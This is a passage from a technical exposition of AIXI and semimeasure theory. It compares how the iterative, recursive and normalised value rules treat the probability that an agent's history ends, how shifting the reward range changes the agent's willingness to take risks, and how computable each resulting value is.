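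Neither theorem covers rewards of both signs, where the agent considers the whole future and not just the next reward. Suppose it can either end its history now or accept a reward of $-1$ at this step and then a constant reward forever. If the constant is 2, continuing is worth $(-1 + 2)/2 = 0.5$, so the agent continues. If the constant is 0.5, continuing is worth $(-1 + 0.5)/2 = -0.25$, so the agent ends its history, even though only one future reward is negative.

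*Bad Universal Priors* shows how zero reward can also determine the behavior of AIXI, which has to learn its environment. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy and define an environment that behaves like the universal mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows that policy. The agent's first deviation leads to what they call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. They then build a new universal mixture that gives this environment weight 1/2 and $\xi$ weight $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

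While the agent obeys, both parts predict the same percepts, so their relative weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation is worth 0 in the first part and at most 1 in the second, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its total value is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. As long as $\xi$ gives the chosen policy a value above $\varepsilon$, AIXI keeps following it. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

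By the equivalence theorem, the environment could stop after the first deviation instead of sending the agent to a hell, and the calculation would be the same. The threat works only because 0 is the lowest reward. If all rewards lay between $-1$ and 0, an ending would be worth as much as the best possible future, and the same construction would give the agent a reason to deviate.

### Adding a constant to every reward

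The signs in Theorems 7 and 8 are special cases of a general effect. If we add a constant $c$ to every reward, a history that ends after $n$ steps gains $c\,(\gamma_1 + \cdots + \gamma_n)$, and an endless one gains $c\,(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \cdots)$. Long histories therefore gain more than short ones when $c$ is positive and lose more when $c$ is negative.

Taking expectations gives

$$V^\pi_{r+c} \;=\; V^\pi_r + c\,D^\pi, \qquad D^\pi = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma_k \cdot \Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ complete steps under } \pi).$$

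$D^\pi$ is the total discount weight of the steps the agent can expect to live through. In a proper measure every history is endless, so $D^\pi$ is the same for all policies, and adding a constant to every reward does not change their ranking. With missing probability, $D^\pi$ depends on the policy, so adding a constant can change the ranking. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant still preserves the ranking, because it multiplies every value by the same number.

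In the risky-action environment, policy A always survives, so $D^A = 1$. Policy B completes at least $k$ steps with probability $2^{-k}$, so $D^B = \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots = \tfrac13$. After the shift,

$$V^A = 1 + c, \qquad V^B = \tfrac23 + \tfrac{c}{3}.$$

Policy B is better when $\tfrac23 + \tfrac{c}{3} > 1 + c$. Subtracting $\tfrac23 + c$ from both sides gives $-\tfrac{2c}{3} > \tfrac13$, so $c < -\tfrac12$.

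| Constant $c$ | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | A |
| $-1/2$ | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | tie |
| $-3/4$ | 1/4 and 5/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 | B |
| $-3$ | $-2$ and $-1$ | $-2$ | $-1/3$ | B |

The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising. Both rewards are still positive, so Theorem 7 applies and the agent would refuse certain immediate death. But at every step it now chooses an action that ends its history half the time.

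One can also describe the switch by the extra reward the agent requires to take the risk. If the safe action gives reward $s$ and the risky one gives $R$, the two policies are worth $s$ and $R/3$, so the agent takes the risk when $R$ is more than $3s$. The risky action must therefore give over $2s$ more than the safe one. In this environment it always gives exactly 1 more, whatever the constant, so the agent takes the risk when $s$ is below 1/2 but not when $s = 1$. If $s$ were 10, the agent would require more than 20 in extra reward to accept the same chance of ending.

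The point at which the agent switches policies depends on its patience. Suppose the discount weights shrink by a tenth at each step instead of by half, with values again scaled so that a steady reward of 1 is worth 1. Policy B is then worth $R/11$, because the agent puts more weight on later rewards that it will probably not live to receive. The agent switches at $c = -0.9$, when the safe reward is 0.1. Under the iterative rule, the two policies are worth $1 + c$ and 0, so the agent switches at $c = -1$.

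Martin and colleagues conclude that the reward range controls how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself, and they suggest that designers might use it as a safety mechanism. Shifting the range has this effect because it adds the constant $c$ to every reward except the implicit zero after the end. In an environment with an explicit death state, one could also add $c$ to the death reward, and every history would gain the same amount.

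This property is awkward for anyone who specifies rewards. Under the recursive rule, choosing rewards between 5 and 6 instead of between 0 and 1 changes how much reward the agent will give up for a greater chance of continuing, even though the choice of range usually seems to be a matter of convenience. The rule itself doesn't determine which range is right.

### A value that programs can approach

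The recursive rule makes approximation easier because distant endings have little effect on the value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two policies agree for the first $k$ steps, their values differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$. With the weights $2^{-t}$, this bound is $2^{-k}$, which is less than a millionth after 20 steps. *Bad Universal Priors* states the bound as a lemma and credits it to Tor Lattimore. The iterative value has no such bound.

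In the environment that made the iterative rule fail, action $\alpha$ pays 1/2 forever. Action $\beta$ pays 1 at every step while a series of checks succeeds, and the history ends at the first check that fails. Under the iterative rule, the right choice depended on whether all of the infinitely many checks succeed. Under the recursive rule, $\beta$ is worth $1 - 2^{-n}$ if it pays $n$ times, which equals the value of $\alpha$ when $n = 1$ and exceeds it from $n = 2$ onwards. So in this environment the agent only needs to know whether the first two checks succeed.

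Leike and Hutter prove the general result for non-negative rewards. They write the best achievable value after a history $h$ as a fraction. The numerator adds up discounted rewards, each multiplied by the probability of the history in which it arrives. The denominator is the probability of $h$ times $\Gamma_t$. Estimates of the numerator and denominator rise towards their true values, because more running time can only raise the estimated probabilities and considering more steps can only add non-negative rewards. Like the mixture's predictions, the value is a ratio of two numbers that can be approximated from below, so it is limit computable.

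It follows that for every universal Turing machine and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some limit-computable policy always stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best recursive value. Under the iterative rule, this is false for at least one universal machine. Little is lost by considering only near-optimal policies, since $\varepsilon$ may shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. An exactly optimal policy is harder to find because two actions may tie. A program can eventually detect that one value is larger than another, but it may never confirm that they are equal. Leike and Hutter's bound for exactly optimal recursive AIXI is therefore one level higher, so a program might need an oracle for the halting problem to approach that policy.

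Limit computability is much weaker than computability. For some universal machines, any computable policy sufficiently close to optimal could be used to solve the halting problem, so no such policy exists.

Part of this argument fails when rewards can be negative. For example, an environment could run a program $q$ before sending its first percept. If $q$ halts, the environment gives a reward of $-1$ once and then 0 forever. If $q$ never halts, no percept arrives. The recursive value is $-1/2$ in the first case and 0 in the second, so an approximation from below would eventually exceed $-1/2$ exactly when $q$ never halts. Running $q$ while watching the approximation would then decide whether $q$ halts. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no such approximation can work for every $q$.

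Wyeth and Hutter point out that the recursive value need not be lower semicomputable when negative rewards are possible. If all the rewards are zero or negative, finding more probability can only lower the estimate, so a program can approach the value from above. If rewards of both signs occur, the estimate may move either way.

A near-optimal policy is still limit computable when rewards are bounded but can be negative, although Leike and Hutter's proof assumes non-negative rewards. Because the rewards are bounded, a program can ignore everything after a sufficiently distant step. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, only finitely many histories and plans remain. Successive approximations to each history's probability converge, so the estimated values of the plans converge too.

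Negative rewards remove the guaranteed lower bound that comes with approximation from below. Wyeth and Hutter note that this stronger property can help prove that AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, converges to the ideal agent, depending on the strength of the proof system it uses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant that makes every reward non-negative could recover the guarantee. But under the recursive rule, that constant may also change which policy is best.

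## Whether missing probability is a forecast of death

The recursive rule values the missing future at zero, and adding a constant to every reward changes how good or bad zero is compared with the other rewards. To choose a better value, we need some idea of what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter describe two readings. Suppose a hypothesis loses 10 per cent of its probability at some step. On the literal reading, it describes a world in which the percepts have a 10 per cent chance of ending at that step. On the other reading, the hypothesis is a predictor that has stopped producing part of its output, leaving 10 per cent of the probability unassigned.

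If a history's ending is an event that can happen, the agent needs a utility for each finite history. If the ending is only a gap in the agent's prediction, there is no event to value, and the agent must either rescale its probabilities or use a decision rule that works with incomplete probabilities.

### The case for each reading

Martin and colleagues defend the literal reading, in which missing probability is the agent's probability of death. They argue that an agent that receives no new percept can never act again. They also point out that this definition of death is general, since for any sequence of risks, one per step, infinitely many semimeasures lose exactly those amounts of probability.

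Consistency also favours the literal reading, that missing probability is a forecast of death. AIXI's weights usually stand for degrees of belief in the candidate environments. In the risky-action environment, action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the history. It would be odd to treat the probability of the reward as part of the environment's description of the world, but the remaining 1/2 as something else.

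The second reading rests on a different account of the mixture, for which Wyeth and Hutter cite Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018). Sterkenburg explains that the same formula can serve two purposes. A Bayesian can treat the candidates as hypotheses about the source of the data, one of which is true. Alternatively, one can treat them as competing forecasters and use the mixture to combine their forecasts, without assuming that any of them describes the source.

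This use of the mixture has its own justification. Because $\xi$ is a weighted sum, $\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ for every candidate $\nu$ and every finite sequence $x$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

The penalty for poor prediction, $-\log_2 \nu(x)$, grows by one bit each time the probability of the actual sequence $x$ halves. With the conventional weights, the mixture's penalty exceeds $\nu$'s by at most $K(\nu)$ bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it. Sterkenburg notes that the argument also works for semimeasures.

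He illustrates the advantage with a pool of forecasters who all treat the data as independent tosses of a biased coin. If each symbol depends on the one before, every forecaster in the pool is wrong about the source. Some may still predict fairly well, and the mixture will do almost as well as the best of them. On this view, a program that halts is like a weather forecaster who submits no forecast for Thursday. It leaves the next symbol unpredicted, which is different from predicting that there won't be one.

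### Where the loss and death come apart

In his 2026 chapter on Solomonoff induction, Sterkenburg objects to reading the missing probability as the chance of something like the end of the universe. Defenders of universal prediction often say that one can encode any prediction problem as a binary sequence. If so, he asks, why not encode the ending in the sequence too?

Part of the answer is that some programs cannot signal their own endings. A program with a planned chance of stopping, as in the risky-action environment, could output a special final percept instead. A program stuck in an endless search never reaches a point where it could do so, because it can't detect that the search will fail. The objection therefore has force against planned endings, but those don't need missing probability. The endings that need it come from programs that get stuck, and these look least like forecasts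 of death.

The universal mixture's losses also depend on factors unrelated to danger. Consider a hypothesis in which the environment sends the same percept exactly $2^k$ times and then stops. A program for it needs little more than the number $k$, so up to a constant factor its weight is at least $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program for $k$. All that weight is lost after $2^k$ steps of this repetitive history. The losses at the next $2^k$ steps add up to at most 1, so they average at most $2^{-k}$. For large $k$ this average is far smaller than the loss at $2^k$, because describing $k$ takes far fewer than $k$ bits. An agent that treated its losses as probabilities of death would therefore consider death much more likely after exactly $2^k$ steps than at most of the next $2^k$ steps.

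Conversely, AIXI could expect to be destroyed without expecting its history to end. Its candidates include worlds in which something crushes the agent's hardware, after which the percepts are blank and the reward is 0 forever. Such a world can be a proper measure, with no missing probability.

Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. That seems right for the universal mixture as a whole, but reading the loss literally, as a chance of death, is still simpler for a particular environment with a stated risk. Sterkenburg favours neither reading. In his thesis he asks what a positive probability of no symbol could mean for a source of data, and in the chapter he adds that it is unclear what it would mean for a predictor to converge on such a source.

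### What an agent learns in a safe environment

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it is a proper measure, so that no history loses probability, and risky otherwise. Their Theorem 9 shows that if the true environment $\mu$ is safe and computable, the per-step loss of probability in the agent's mixture $\xi$ goes to zero with probability 1, whatever actions the agent takes.

The proof uses the standard result that the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones. The true probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 1, so the mixture's probabilities eventually add up to nearly 1, and almost no probability is missing.

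A deterministic environment shows how quickly this must happen. Let $\ell_t$ be the mixture's per-step loss at step $t$. The mixture gives the percept that actually arrives a probability of at most $1-\ell_t$. But the mixture's probability for the whole history never falls below $w_\mu$, because the true environment contributes that much at every length. Hence

$$\prod_t (1-\ell_t) \;\ge\; w_\mu, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sum_t \ell_t \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

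If $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, the estimated chances of ending add up to at most about 69 over the whole future. The agent can put the chance at one half or more at most 100 times, and at 10 per cent or more at most 657 times.

This result is consistent with both readings. On the literal reading, an agent in a safe world gradually learns that it is safe. On the other, each new percept rules out the programs that had already stopped, so the pooled prediction is missing less probability in the long run. To tell the readings apart, we need an environment that can end.

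### Surviving a risk as evidence of safety

For a risky environment $\mu$, Martin and colleagues construct a riskless counterpart, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, by dividing the probabilities of the possible percepts at each step by their sum, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The relative probabilities of the percepts are the same in both environments, and the only difference is that $\mu$ may send no percept.

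Suppose $\mu$ has a loss of 10 per cent at some step. The percept that arrives then has 0.9 times the probability in $\mu$ that it has in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, whichever percept it is. By Bayes' rule, the odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ shrink by the factor 0.9. In general, after a history $h$ of $n$ complete steps,

$$\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h)} \;=\; \frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}}\,\prod_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\text{loss of }\mu\text{ at step }k\bigr).$$

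No factor exceeds 1, so the odds of the risky environment can never rise, even when $\mu$ is the true environment (Theorem 10).

The table shows an agent that faces a true risk of 10 per cent at every step. For simplicity, the agent considers only $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ and starts with even odds between them.

| Steps survived | Odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ | Belief in $\mu$ | Estimated risk at the next step |
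|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.003% | 0.0003% |

After 50 steps, the odds have fallen to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, of their initial value. The agent estimates the risk at the next step as one in 2,000, but the true risk is still one in ten.

For a computable $\mu$, AIXI would probably start with odds that favour $\mu$ over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, because a program for $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ can consist of the program for $\mu$ plus a fixed instruction to rescale. If that instruction adds 20 bits, the initial odds are about a million to one. With a 10 per cent risk per step, the odds become even after 132 survived steps. With a risk of one in a million per step, they become even after about 14 million.

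Martin and colleagues find the theorem counterintuitive and explain it as an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Only the agent's own death could favour $\mu$ over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, and the agent can't learn from that. At the first step in the table, the agent gives death a probability of 5 per cent, and dying would prove $\mu$ right. If the agent survives, its belief in $\mu$ falls from 50 to about 47.4 per cent. The average over both outcomes is $0.05 \times 100\% + 0.95 \times 47.4\%$, or 50 per cent, as Bayes' rule requires, but a living agent only ever holds the lower figure.

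The agent reasons correctly here. Surviving 50 steps multiplies its odds of being in $\mu$ by 0.005, which is also the true probability of surviving 50 steps in $\mu$. If half of a large group of agents lived in $\mu$ and half in the safe environment $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, about 99.5 per cent of those still alive after 50 steps would be in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. A survivor in $\mu$ is very wrong about its world, but such survivors are as rare as its beliefs imply.

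Indirect evidence of danger doesn't help separate these two hypotheses. Suppose the agent is a robot that watches other robots fall into a pit. The riskless counterpart predicts the same falls with the same relative probabilities, and differs only in predicting that this robot's own percepts never stop. So only the agent's initial weights can favour the environment in which it is as vulnerable as the others.

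### What Theorem 11 establishes

Theorem 11 extends the result from one pair of hypotheses to AIXI's whole mixture. If $\mu$ is computable and risky, the per-step loss of $\xi$ along any action sequence goes to zero with $\mu$-probability 1. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI becomes certain in the long run that its actual course of action will not kill it, whatever the true risk is.

Their proof measures how far the mixture's predictions are from those of $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Let $d_t$ be the squared difference between the two at step $t$, summed over the possible percepts. Then

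$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_\mu[d_t] \;\le\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}[d_t] \;\le\; K(\mu_{\text{norm}})\ln 2 .$$

The first inequality holds because $\mu$ never gives a history more probability than $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ does. The second is Solomonoff's standard bound for a mixture that learns a computable measure. Since the first sum is finite, its terms go to zero.

Under a constant risk, however, those terms would go to zero anyway. With a 10 per cent risk per step, the histories that reach step $t$ have a total $\mu$-probability of $0.9^{t-1}$. The squared difference $d_t$ is never more than 2, so the first sum is at most $2(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots) = 20$ for any predictor, including one that never learns. Endless histories have $\mu$-probability 0 in this environment, so a claim about what happens "with $\mu$-probability 1" as $t$ goes to infinity also holds trivially.

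In other risky environments, endless survival has positive probability. If the risks are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, about 58 per cent of histories never end. But then the true risk also goes to zero, so the agent's estimate is right in the limit. More generally, the endless histories along which the risks have an infinite sum form a set of $\mu$-probability 0. Along every other endless history the sum is finite, so the true risk goes to zero. There is therefore $\mu$-probability 0 that the agent's estimate goes to zero while the true risk does not.

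The second inequality in the proof is the informative one because it measures histories by $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, under which they always continue. It implies that, with $\mu_{\text{norm}}$-probability 1, the mixture's predictions converge to those of the riskless environment and its loss converges to zero. So if the percepts keep coming, the agent's estimate of the risk will almost certainly converge to zero, even though under $\mu$ the percepts were almost certain to stop.

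A similar result holds for finite histories. Suppose the agent always takes action 2 in the risky-action environment. In the riskless counterpart, it receives a reward of 2 every time, so the earlier calculation for deterministic environments applies with $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ in place of $\mu$. If $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ has weight $2^{-100}$, the estimated risks along a surviving history add up to at most about 69. An agent that survived 1,000 risky steps would therefore have estimated the risk at below 7 per cent per step on average, when the true risk was 50 per cent. The chance of surviving that long is $2^{-1000}$.

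All of this holds only if the agent's hypotheses include the riskless counterpart, as AIXI's do when $\mu$ is computable. An agent whose hypotheses all include a 10 per cent risk at every step will always estimate the risk at 10 per cent.

These results make the loss a poor gauge of danger late in an agent's life, because if percepts keep coming, the loss almost certainly goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true risk. The second reading explains this easily, since each new percept is evidence against predictors that have stopped. But the results don't refute the literal reading, because repeated survival would also lower a forecast of death, as it would for someone who has crossed a supposedly rotten bridge fifty times.

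### Why an agent that never jumps keeps its fear of jumping

Theorem 11 concerns only the actions the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this limit with an agent beside a cliff. Action $a$ is to stay put, which is completely safe and always produces the same percept. Action $a'$ is to jump, which is certain to kill the agent.

While the agent stays put, $\mu$ loses no probability. A rival hypothesis in which jumping is harmless makes the same predictions about staying put, so the odds between the two never change. After a million steps, the agent may be practically certain that it will live forever on its present course, and still as convinced as on the first day that jumping would kill it. (The rival cannot be the normalised environment in the strict sense. No percept has positive probability after a jump, so rescaling would divide zero by zero. The rival must supply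 some percept of its own, such as a soft landing.)

Whether AIXI jumps depends on how much weight it initially gives to a harmless fall. Martin and colleagues write that it will never jump, but their theorem on avoiding death covers only an agent that knows its environment.

The risky-action environment shows how the initial weights decide this. Suppose the agent considers only the true environment $\mu$ and its riskless counterpart, in which action 2 always pays 2. Let $p$ be its initial belief in $\mu$. Under the recursive rule, always taking action 1 is worth 1 in both environments, while always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 in $\mu$ and 2 in the counterpart. The risky policy is better when

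$$\tfrac23\,p + 2(1-p) \;>\; 1, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < \tfrac34 .$$

An agent that starts at $p = 0.9$ takes action 1 forever. It never tests the risk, so its belief in the danger stays at 0.9. An agent that starts at $p = 0.7$ takes action 2, which may kill it. The odds of $\mu$ halve with each step it survives, so after ten steps its belief in $\mu$ has dropped to about 0.2 per cent.

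The forecasting view of the mixture has the same limitation. The bound on the prediction penalty applies only to percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of predictions about actions the agent never tries.

### How far two value rules can disagree

Suppose two utility functions $u$ and $v$ agree on every infinite history and differ by at most $D$ on every finite one. Both rank policies by expected utility under the same probability measure $P$, which includes the finite histories as outcomes. The infinite histories cancel when we subtract one value from the other:

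$$\bigl|V_u^\pi - V_v^\pi\bigr| \;=\; \Bigl|\sum_{x\ \text{finite}} P(x)\,\bigl(u(x)-v(x)\bigr)\Bigr| \;\le\; D \sum_{x\ \text{finite}} P(x) .$$

The last sum is the probability that the history ever ends under the policy $\pi$. The values that two rules assign to a policy can therefore differ by at most $D$ times this probability.

The difference between the iterative and recursive values sometimes reaches this limit. For the plan of taking action 2 only at step 10, the two values given earlier, about 0.5005 and 0.9995, differ by 0.499. This is the probability of ending, 1/2, times the earlier reward that the iterative rule cancels, $1 - 2^{-9}$.

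To apply the bound later in a history, we need the agent's estimate of the probability that the history will end at any time from then on. This total can be large even if the chance of ending at the next step is small, because small chances can add up. Along the path taken, though, the total goes to zero. In a deterministic safe environment, the mixture's probability for the actual history never rises and never falls below $w_\mu$, so it converges to a positive limit. The ratio of this limit to the current value is the agent's estimate of the probability that the history will continue forever just as it actually will, and this ratio tends to 1. In a stochastic safe environment, a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which Sterkenburg uses to show that mixtures learn, gives the same result with probability 1. In a risky environment, the result holds along the histories that continue, as measured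 by $\mu_{\text{norm}}$.

So the choice between the iterative and recursive rules eventually makes almost no difference to the value of the path the agent is on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both rules count only future rewards, normalized to the scale of a single reward, then $D$ is at most 1 at every step, and the disagreement shrinks as the probability of ending shrinks.

For other utilities, $D$ may stay large while the remaining rewards shrink. For example, a rule might subtract a fixed penalty of 1 for any ending. With the discount weights $2^{-t}$, all the rewards after step 20 are together worth less than a millionth. An estimated 0.1 per cent chance of ending lowers expected utility by 0.001, over a thousand times as much. The penalty stops influencing the agent only if the probability of ending falls faster than the discount weights.

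The bound also lets the two rules disagree widely about untried actions, for which the agent's estimate of an ending may never fall. The earlier agent with a belief of 0.7 in the risky environment is an example. The safe policy has no chance of ending the history and is worth 1 under both rules. Always taking action 2 has a 0.7 chance of ending the history and is worth about 1.07 under the recursive rule but 0.6 under the iterative one. Under the iterative rule, the best policy that uses action 2 takes it once, at the first step, and is worth 0.975. The recursive agent therefore always takes action 2, while the iterative agent always follows the safe policy.

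If the recursive agent survives ten risky steps, the two rules' values for continuing differ by only about 0.0015. After ten safe steps, the iterative agent still believes that action 2 is probably dangerous, and the two rules would still lead it to opposite choices.

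## Rescaling the missing probability away

An agent can also rescale its predictions before it plans, so that the probabilities sum to one. Every history then continues forever, and the agent has no early endings to value. Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, asks whether the missing probability is a "feature" or a "bug" of universal prediction, and an agent that rescales treats it as a bug.

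Ray Solomonoff, who proposed universal prediction in 1964, published the usual method in 1978. Martin and colleagues used it to build the riskless counterpart of a risky environment. For any semimeasure $\nu$, it starts with $\nu_{\text{norm}}(\epsilon) = 1$ and then divides each next-symbol probability by their sum:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xa) \;=\; \nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(xa)}{\sum_{b}\nu(xb)} .$$

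For example, if $\nu$ assigns probability 0.3 to the next symbol being 1 and 0.1 to it being 0, the normalised probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. They add up to 1, and the symbol 1 is still three times as probable as 0.

Leike proves that normalisation never lowers the probability of a string. The universal prior $M$ is the counterpart of AIXI's mixture $\xi$ for sequences without actions. Its normalised version $M_{\text{norm}}$ is at least as large as $M$ on every string, so it can still learn every computable measure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, conclude that $M_{\text{norm}}$ predicts just as well as $M$.

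### When one hypothesis stops and another continues

Suppose a predictor mixes two hypotheses. The first has a weight of 0.9 and stops now, so it gives no probability to any next symbol. The second has a weight of 0.1 and predicts the symbol 1 with probability 0.8 and the symbol 0 with probability 0.2. The mixture gives the two symbols probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.9 is missing. Dividing these probabilities by their sum, 0.1, gives 0.8 and 0.2, which are the second hypothesis's predictions. Rescaling would give the same result if the second hypothesis had a weight of one in a billion.

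In the normalised prediction, each hypothesis counts in proportion to its current weight times the probability it gives to another symbol arriving. The prediction is therefore the ordinary conditional probability of the next symbol, given that there is one.

This assumption is harmless for a forecaster. If no symbol arrives, there is no outcome to score the forecast against, and if one does arrive, it refutes the first hypothesis anyway. But an agent's actions can affect whether another percept arrives.

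### The implied value of an ending

To use normalisation as a decision rule, the agent rescales the probabilities of the possible percepts after each history and action. Let $\ell$ be the per-step loss. Let $G$ be the sum, over the percepts that may arrive, of each percept's original probability times the value of its reward and the future after it. The rescaled value is

$$V \;=\; \frac{G}{1-\ell}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad V \;=\; G + \ell\,V .$$

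Normalisation multiplies the missing probability $\ell$ by $V$, the average value of the continuations the agent does predict, whereas the recursive rule multiplies it by zero. Under normalisation, an ending is therefore worth as much as carrying on. This value depends on the agent's beliefs and on what it plans to do next, so it is not a fixed number for each finite history.

In the risky-action environment, normalisation means that the agent receives a reward of 2 at every step under policy B. Every ending $x_n$ is worth 2, counting both the rewards already received and those the agent would have received later. Policy B is therefore worth 2, more than the safe policy A, which is worth 1.

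The size of the risk makes no difference. If action 2 ended the history 999,999 times in a million, policy B would still be worth 2. The agent would even take this risk at every step for a reward of 1.01.

Normalisation solves one problem with the recursive rule. The rescaled environment is a proper measure, so adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the agent's choices.

Normalised values depend on how a hypothesis represents the danger. Martin and colleagues showed that replacing missing probability with a death state of reward 0 leaves the recursive value unchanged. The same replacement changes the normalised value. With a death state, there is no missing probability to rescale, so policy B's normalised value is 2/3, compared with 2 in the original version.

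An agent that gives equal weight to the two versions ends up undecided. When it considers action 2, the reward of 2 has probability 1/2, the death percept has probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is missing. Rescaling raises the first two figures to 2/3 and 1/3. Survival is equally likely in both versions, so these figures are the same at every step, and policy B is worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-k}\left(\tfrac23\right)^k \;=\; 2\cdot\tfrac12 \;=\; 1 .$$

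That equals the value of policy A. The two versions describe the same chance of never receiving another reward, but the agent's choice depends on how much weight it gives each version.

### Actions that end every predicted history

If an action is certain to end the history, every percept has probability 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Leike, Leike and Hutter, and Martin and colleagues all define normalisation the same way, and none adds a rule for this case. One could give such an action the value 0, as the recursive rule does, but then even a tiny chance of survival could raise an action's value from 0 to that of a safe action.

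The problem does not arise for the universal prior $M$ because, as Leike and Hutter note, $M$ gives every finite string a positive probability. The same holds for AIXI's mixture. One of its candidate environments sends random percepts whatever the agent does, so some continuation always has positive probability.

The agent's decision may then depend on very improbable hypotheses. Suppose an agent stands beside a cliff, where staying put gives a reward of 0.9 forever. It is 99.9999 per cent sure that jumping would end its history, and assigns the remaining one-in-a-million probability to jumping leading to a reward of 1 forever. The recursive value of jumping is one millionth, but the normalised value is 1, so an agent that uses the normalised value jumps.

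The agent's weights here depend on the action it is considering. The more dangerous a hypothesis makes an action, the less that hypothesis affects the action's value. For example, the agent counts the fatal-fall hypothesis almost fully when it evaluates staying put, but when it evaluates jumping, it counts only the hypothesis that it would survive.

### Keeping only the programs that never stop

Another method removes every program with finite output before any rescaling. Leike and Hutter call the result the measure mixture and credit it to a 1983 paper by Péter Gács:

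$$\overline{M}(x) \;=\; \lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{|y|=n} M(xy).$$

A program that stops after ten symbols contributes nothing to the sum once $xy$ is longer than that. As $y$ gets longer, the sum approaches the probability that the sequence begins with $x$ and never ends. These probabilities are additive, but their total $\overline{M}(\epsilon)$ is less than 1. Dividing them all by this constant gives a proper measure.

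Stepwise normalisation assumes only that the next symbol will arrive, while the rescaled measure mixture assumes that every later symbol will too. Suppose one hypothesis, with weight 0.9, predicts that the sequence will end after ten 1s, and another, with weight 0.1, predicts 0s forever. Stepwise normalisation gives the first symbol a 90 per cent chance of being 1, whereas the rescaled measure mixture gives it no chance of being 1 because the first hypothesis predicts a finite sequence.

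The same construction works for the histories a policy produces in an environment. Leike and Hutter compare the measure mixture to the iterative value, which also counts only endless histories. Rescaling divides the iterative value by the probability of surviving forever. The table compares the rules in the risky-action environment.

| Plan | Iterative | Recursive | Stepwise normalisation | Measure mixture, rescaled |
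|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 (policy A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 once, then action 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Always action 2 (policy B) | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | undefined |

Policy B has no chance of surviving forever, so its rescaled value is 0 divided by 0. The same happens with any constant risk per step. Stepwise normalisation avoids this problem because it uses only the probability of surviving a single step.

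For AIXI the divisor is positive, since its mixture includes environments that never end under any policy. But dividing by it undoes the iterative rule's caution. Suppose an agent gives 99.9 per cent of its weight to the risky-action environment and 0.1 per cent to a version in which action 2 is safe. Only the safe version contributes to policy B's iterative value, which is $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$. Dividing by the survival probability, 0.001, brings the value back to 2.

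### How hard the rescaled priors are to approximate

Leike and Hutter worked out how closely a program can approximate each version of the universal prior. The results for the measure mixture in the last two rows are lower bounds on difficulty for certain universal machines, and the difficulty might be lower for others.

| Prior | Probability of a whole string | Predictions of the next symbols |
|---|---|---|
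| $M$ | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| $M_{\text{norm}}$ | limit computable | limit computable |
| $\overline{M}$ | not limit computable | not limit computable |
| $\overline{M}$, rescaled | not limit computable | not limit computable |

Stepwise normalisation needs the values of $M$ for only finitely many strings, and the sums it divides by are never zero. Since the estimates of these values converge, so do the estimates of their ratios. The estimated ratios need not rise steadily, however, because Putnam's argument rules out a universal measure that a program can approximate from below.

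An agent that plans with the normalised $\xi$ can therefore still have near-optimal policies that are limit computable, by the same argument as for the recursive rule with bounded rewards.

To show that the measure mixture is harder, Leike and Hutter again use $\Pi^0_2$ questions, here in the form "does every $k$ have an $i$ that passes a computable check?" For question number $n$, they define a program that proceeds as follows:

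1. Write $n+1$ ones and then a zero.
2. Search for an $i$ that passes the check for $k=0$. If the search succeeds, write another zero.
3. Repeat the search for $k=1$, $k=2$ and so on, writing a zero after each success.

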